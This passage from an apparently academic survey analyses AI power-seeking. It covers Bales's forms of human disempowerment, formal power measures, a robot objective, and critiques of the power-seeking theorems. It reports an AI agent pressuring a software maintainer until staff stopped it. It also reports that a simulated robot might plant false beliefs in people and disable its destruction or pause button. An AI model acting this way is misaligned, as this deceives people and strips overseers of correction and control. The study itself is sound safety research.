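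The case also shows why timing matters to Lazar's third condition. AISI's staff stopped the agent once they noticed what it was doing, but it had already put pressure on the maintainer, so they controlled only whether the attempt continued.

### Three kinds of human disempowerment

Some researchers worry that AI systems could one day seize enough power to disempower humanity. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks what this would involve. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and won't care about human flourishing, though he has doubts about how far they will seek power. He distinguishes three results:

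- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales argues that AI systems can gain power without people losing it, and that the opposite view confuses power-over with power-to. If an AI system gains power over people, they are subject to it. But the usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, because money and technology are useful for many goals. One agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, and her patients can also do more than before.

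AI systems might still want power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this is most likely if the systems are strong enough to control people but not so strong that they have nothing to gain or fear from them. Even then, the systems might find it cheaper and safer to pay people than to force them. Whether paying people could still amount to domination depends partly on whether benefiting them is enough to rule it out, or whether the power holder must also act for their sake.

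Whether AI systems incapacitate people depends heavily on the systems' goals. A system that only has to advise on a share purchase within the next minute needs few resources. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, for as long as possible, might take resources that people need to live. It could do this without giving anyone an order, so people could be incapacitated without being dominated.

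Systems with limited goals would also have little reason to steer civilisation. But people could lose their influence over civilisation's direction and still live well. Bales imagines that humans keep control of most of the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide its future. He accepts that some people wouldn't call this disempowerment. The warehouse is a smaller example of how one of the three can occur without the others. If nobody can appeal against the learning program, it may dominate Ben, even if it gives him better weekends than Ana did and he can still vote.

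Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require strong assumptions about AI systems' abilities and goals, and that the case for those assumptions is speculative. This seems right about systems that try to take control. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that many systems with limited goals could together have a similar effect. For example, if every warehouse in Ben's region used a learning program just to fill its own shifts, competition might keep them all open at weekends, though legislators could still require them to close. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why such means of correction would fail. Here, they would have to explain why the legislators couldn't pass the law or get the companies to obey it.

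## Calculating power in formal models of artificial agents

Predictions that AI systems will seek power usually concern systems whose goals nobody knows yet. Researchers therefore look for things that would help with almost any goal. A robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, and it can't prove theorems or run a warehouse then either, so staying on is useful whatever the robot is for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such things convergent instrumental goals. Money, information and computing power are other common examples, and many researchers use "power" as the general word for all of them. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a 2022 report on the danger from power-seeking AI, calls power "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives" and says that this is true "almost by definition", in a passage that Tarsney (2025) quotes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

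This is a kind of power-to, so proving that AI systems will tend to seek it doesn't prove that they will seek power over anyone. Ana's control of the rota, by contrast, gives her power over Ben but would help her with few goals outside the warehouse.

### The best result, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into a number. They model the world as a set of states and a goal as a reward for being in each state. They then ask how well an agent could do from its present state under each possible goal, and take the average:

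POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state and R(s) is its reward. V(s) is the total reward from s onwards under the best possible plan. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

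The formula is much simpler if the agent moves to one of k final outcomes on its next step and stays there. The best plan then earns the value of the best outcome at every later step, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ) times that value. The factor in front cancels this, so the agent's power is just the average value of its best outcome. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the best of k values is below x with probability xᵏ. Its average is therefore

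∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

An agent with one possible outcome scores 0.5, an agent with two scores 0.67, and an agent with three scores 0.75. Each additional outcome raises the score by less, and going from 99 to 100 outcomes raises it by only about 0.0001.

An outcome adds less to an agent's power if the agent can't hold on to it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state that it has to leave at once. It can be in the neighbouring state only every other step, so its score is less than 0.67 (0.61 with γ = 0.5).

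The score also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is being switched off, a machine that is already off has the highest possible score. Turner and colleagues deal with this by asking what is true for most ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the states. For example, a robot might be able to either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of two rooms. If these three outcomes have different rewards, shutting down is best in only a third of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

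These results concern agents that always choose the best plan, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures, if changing some setting can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another.

### Information from actions to observations

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment that doesn't mention goals. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the capacity of a channel, as if the agent were using its actions to send messages to its own sensors:

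E = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the action, S′ is the later observation, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The bracket gives how much learning the action would reduce uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) on the available actions, including those the agent would never use.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when the results of actions aren't random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Four results give 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to pick out one of four. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state. Someone with ten buttons that all ring the same bell therefore has no empowerment.

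Empowerment can also measure power over another person if we restrict what counts as an observation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the part of the future an agent wants to control. If Ana's sensor registers only whether Ben works on Saturday, and he has a 70% chance of working if she asks him and a 20% chance if she doesn't, her empowerment is about 0.19 bits. If she can also leave him off the rota, so that he certainly doesn't work, it rises to about 0.50 bits. It would be 1 bit if Ben always did as she asked.

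In Dahl's example of a son who always does the opposite of what his father asks, the father's empowerment is 1 bit, although Dahl's formula gives his power as −1. Empowerment seems the better measure here if the father knows what his son is like, since he can ask for the opposite of what he wants. But the short-sighted neighbour who sends B indoors without knowing it also has 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment measures what somebody could do with the right knowledge, so it can overstate what they can do on purpose.

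### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney compares positions without giving each one a number. Because plans can have uncertain results, he associates each plan with a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. In the simplest of his four orderings, one position gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does, and some others too.

He then asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, that no goal is ruled out in advance and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. For example, the agent might choose between a position with three outcomes and a position with only two of those three. There is a 1/3 chance that its favourite is the extra outcome, in which case it chooses the first position. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer either position, and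 if it tosses a coin, it has a 1/2 chance of choosing the first. Overall, it chooses the position with three outcomes with probability 2/3.

The tendency becomes stronger if the larger set goes beyond the smaller one in every direction. For example, any agent that isn't indifferent among three outcomes would rather be able to give any one of them an 80% chance, with 10% for each of the others, than a 60% chance, with 20% for each of the others. Tarsney's other two orderings allow us to relabel outcomes before comparing the sets, so a choice among three beaches can count as more power than a choice between two mountains.

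But many positions can't be ranked against each other. For example, chance might decide whether Ben spends Saturday at home, at his football match or at the warehouse. In one position, he can rule out any one of the three, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, he can give any one of them a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. Each position gives him lotteries that the other doesn't.

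- If he dreads the warehouse (value 0) and likes the other two equally (value 1), ruling it out is worth 1 to him, and raising the chance of one of the others is worth only 0.8.
- If he cares only about the match (value 1, with 0 for the others), ruling something out is worth 0.5 and raising the chance of the match is worth 0.6.

Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict even which option a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about what agents tend to want. Averaging over independent, uniform values would rank ruling out slightly higher, at 0.625 against 0.6, but this ranking depends on the assumed distribution of values and would be wrong for a population of people like the Ben who cares only about the match.

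### Taking away one of Ben's options

Now suppose Ben can choose any of the three options. The match is on the company's sports ground, and Ana, who has the key, locks the gate. The table shows his power before and after she locks it, and what it would be if he then lost another option.

| Outcomes Ben can choose | Average best value | Empowerment | Set of lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, match or warehouse | 0.75 | 1.58 bits | largest |
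| Home or warehouse | 0.67 | 1 bit | part of the set above |
| Home only | 0.50 | 0 bits | part of both sets above |

Ana's power over Ben appears as her ability to move him from the first row to the second. But the fall from 0.75 to 0.67 is an average over what he might want. Two times in three, the match isn't his favourite and he loses nothing. Otherwise he loses the difference between his best and second-best outcomes, which averages 0.25, so the overall average loss is a third of that, or about 0.08. The actual Ben loses either nothing or a particular amount, and we can't tell which from the score. It would also be 0.67 if he had lost the warehouse and kept the match.

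The score also doesn't depend on why the gate is locked. Ana may want Ben at work, she may have forgotten about the match, or a storm may have flooded the pitch. To connect the fall in Ben's score to Ana, we have to compare what would happen if she wanted the gate open with what would happen if she wanted it locked, which is Goldman's test again. If the groundsman would have locked it whatever she wanted, she can't raise Ben's score back to 0.75.

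All these measures can miss a threat, which is their biggest problem. Ana's threat of night shifts replaced the outcome Ben valued at 10 with one he values at 4, and left the one he values at 7 unchanged. He still has two outcomes, so his average stays at 0.67 and his empowerment at 1 bit. On Tarsney's simplest ordering, Ben has no more power before the threat than after it, or after it than before, and the two positions are equal after relabelling. Yet this is one of the clearest cases of power over Ben, and the one Wartenberg's definition handles best.

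We could solve this by using Ben's own values instead of an average over possible ones. The best he can do then falls from 10 to 7, and that drop of 3 is exactly what he loses because of the threat. The measure would no longer work for agents whose goals we don't know, and we used averaging to handle those agents. But this matters much less for people, because we can usually ask them what their goals are.

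### Measuring the power of people around a robot

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for a robot that is supposed to make people more powerful without guessing what they want. A person's power is

W = log₂ X, where X is the sum of Vᶻ over all the goals the person might have

V is the probability that the person would reach a goal if they had that goal, given their limitations and how the robot and other people will behave. The exponent z (ζ in the paper) is greater than 1, to favour reliable results. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. With z = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, gives log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

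Because V allows for people's mistakes, more options aren't always better. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot would stop adding to a menu at about (eᵝ − 1)/(z − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. With β = 2 and z = 2 this is about six, and the person would then pick correctly about 60% of the time. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

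The robot also has to weigh one person's power against another's. At any moment, each person in effect contributes −1/X to the robot's score, so reducing Ben from two certain options to one changes his contribution from −1/2 to −1. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule to protect a person's last choice. A colleague who already has two options contributes −1/2 and can never reach 0, so no gain to that colleague alone could make up for Ben's loss. Gains to several colleagues could, however. If two of them went from two options to five, each would gain 0.3, and the total of 0.6 would outweigh Ben's loss of 0.5.

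Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the test involved only one robot and one simulated person, a much simpler setting than a workplace. Their analysis of other situations also found less welcome behaviour. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to reach their goals. It would generally disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might also disable the pause button if it estimated that it was useful enough.

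In the button example, a person can have a lot of power-to even while the robot has a lot of power over them. V depends on what the robot plans to do, so the person's score stays high if the robot could lock every door but plans to keep them open. The person can go anywhere, but only as long as the robot's plans don't change.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the robot similarly, measuring a person's empowerment after averaging over the robot's actions. If a robot always responds correctly to a panel with two buttons, the person pressing them has 1 bit of empowerment. If it responds correctly 90% of the time, they have 0.53 bits, and if it responds at random, they have none. A programmer who can choose among these robots can therefore set the person's empowerment anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. That range measures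 the programmer's power over the person better than the person's empowerment under the chosen robot does.

### Three things called power

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that the debate about power-seeking AI runs together three things.

- **Resource control power** is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity, including by directing what other people do. The President of the United States has a great deal of it.
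- **Goal robust power** is being well placed to achieve one's own goal even if things go wrong. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of it than one who can't.
- **Goal agnostic power** is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

Being president gives enormous control over resources but gets in the way of a baseball career or a private life. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would avoid the presidency. Money isn't always goal robust power either, since it's of little use to someone who wants to be a monk.

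It is a mistake to establish a claim about one sense of power and then draw a conclusion about another. An agent with a distant goal will normally want to be well placed to achieve it. Even if we call this "seeking power", it doesn't follow that the agent will want to control humanity's resources. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI system that calculates digits of π. It might do better to support an economy that keeps producing and improving chips than to seize the world's chip factories. But it might take drastic measures if people threatened its survival or if it needed huge amounts of a material they also needed. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, but this is a personal estimate, not one calculated from a model.

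The measures of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney are closest to goal agnostic power. Tarsney's example of friends ordering a pizza shows that Bales's warning about confusing power-to with power-over applies to them too. The friends all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any one of them could get other toppings by suggesting them. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense, without reducing anyone else's power. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. So seeking power is likely to mean taking it from others when people's goals conflict and nobody defers. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions to future work, and Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower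 others.

### What the theorems establish

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three increasingly strong claims. The first is that some things would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the power-seeking theorems support only weaker ones.

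This is a fair description of Turner and colleagues' results. They prove that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown tend to be optimal, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even close off options, because it could leave an agent with fewer others to deal with.

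Thorstad also objects to counting possible goals without asking how designers choose them. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts, helping her would usually not be the best one. But this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to attack her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorems don't establish this. Counting is good evidence about real systems only if training produces different goals about as often as shuffling would.

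The count also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the robot can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot can otherwise settle in one of two rooms, its favourite outcome is in Dreamland with probability 10/12. By the reasoning that made the robot avoid shutdown, it will now probably choose Dreamland.

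Defenders of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference among the ten states. But then how the agent values its outcomes is what matters, and counting them is much less informative. They could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have a simple way to keep agents out of trouble. Ben's score has the same weakness. If we count gardening at home and watching television at home as separate outcomes, locking the sports ground lowers his score from 0.80 to 0.75 instead of from 0.75 to 0.67.

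Tarsney's paper partly answers Thorstad and Gallow. Thorstad objects that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning, in which each state has a fixed reward, to model supposedly brilliant agents. Tarsney doesn't need this assumption, although he still assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He also shows that an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get a set of lotteries that is larger in every direction.

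Tarsney concedes that his results may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is dangerous, because many real choices can't be ranked by power. The results predict more if one system has a good chance of becoming able to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because nearly every goal would be easier to achieve from that position. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

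He says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is reasonable, but his theorems don't provide such a figure for choices where gaining power has drawbacks. As he says, the most useful probabilities would be for an agent that has only a limited chance of success and would face severe consequences if it failed.

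Even with three outcomes, the risk an agent would take to gain access to another one can vary a great deal. Suppose an agent can already secure outcomes worth 7 and 4 to it, and could gain access to a third worth 10 by risking an outcome worth 0. It will take any risk below 30%. If it can already secure the outcomes worth 10 and 7, it won't take any risk to gain access to the one worth 4. In both cases, going from two outcomes to three would raise its score from 0.67 to 0.75.
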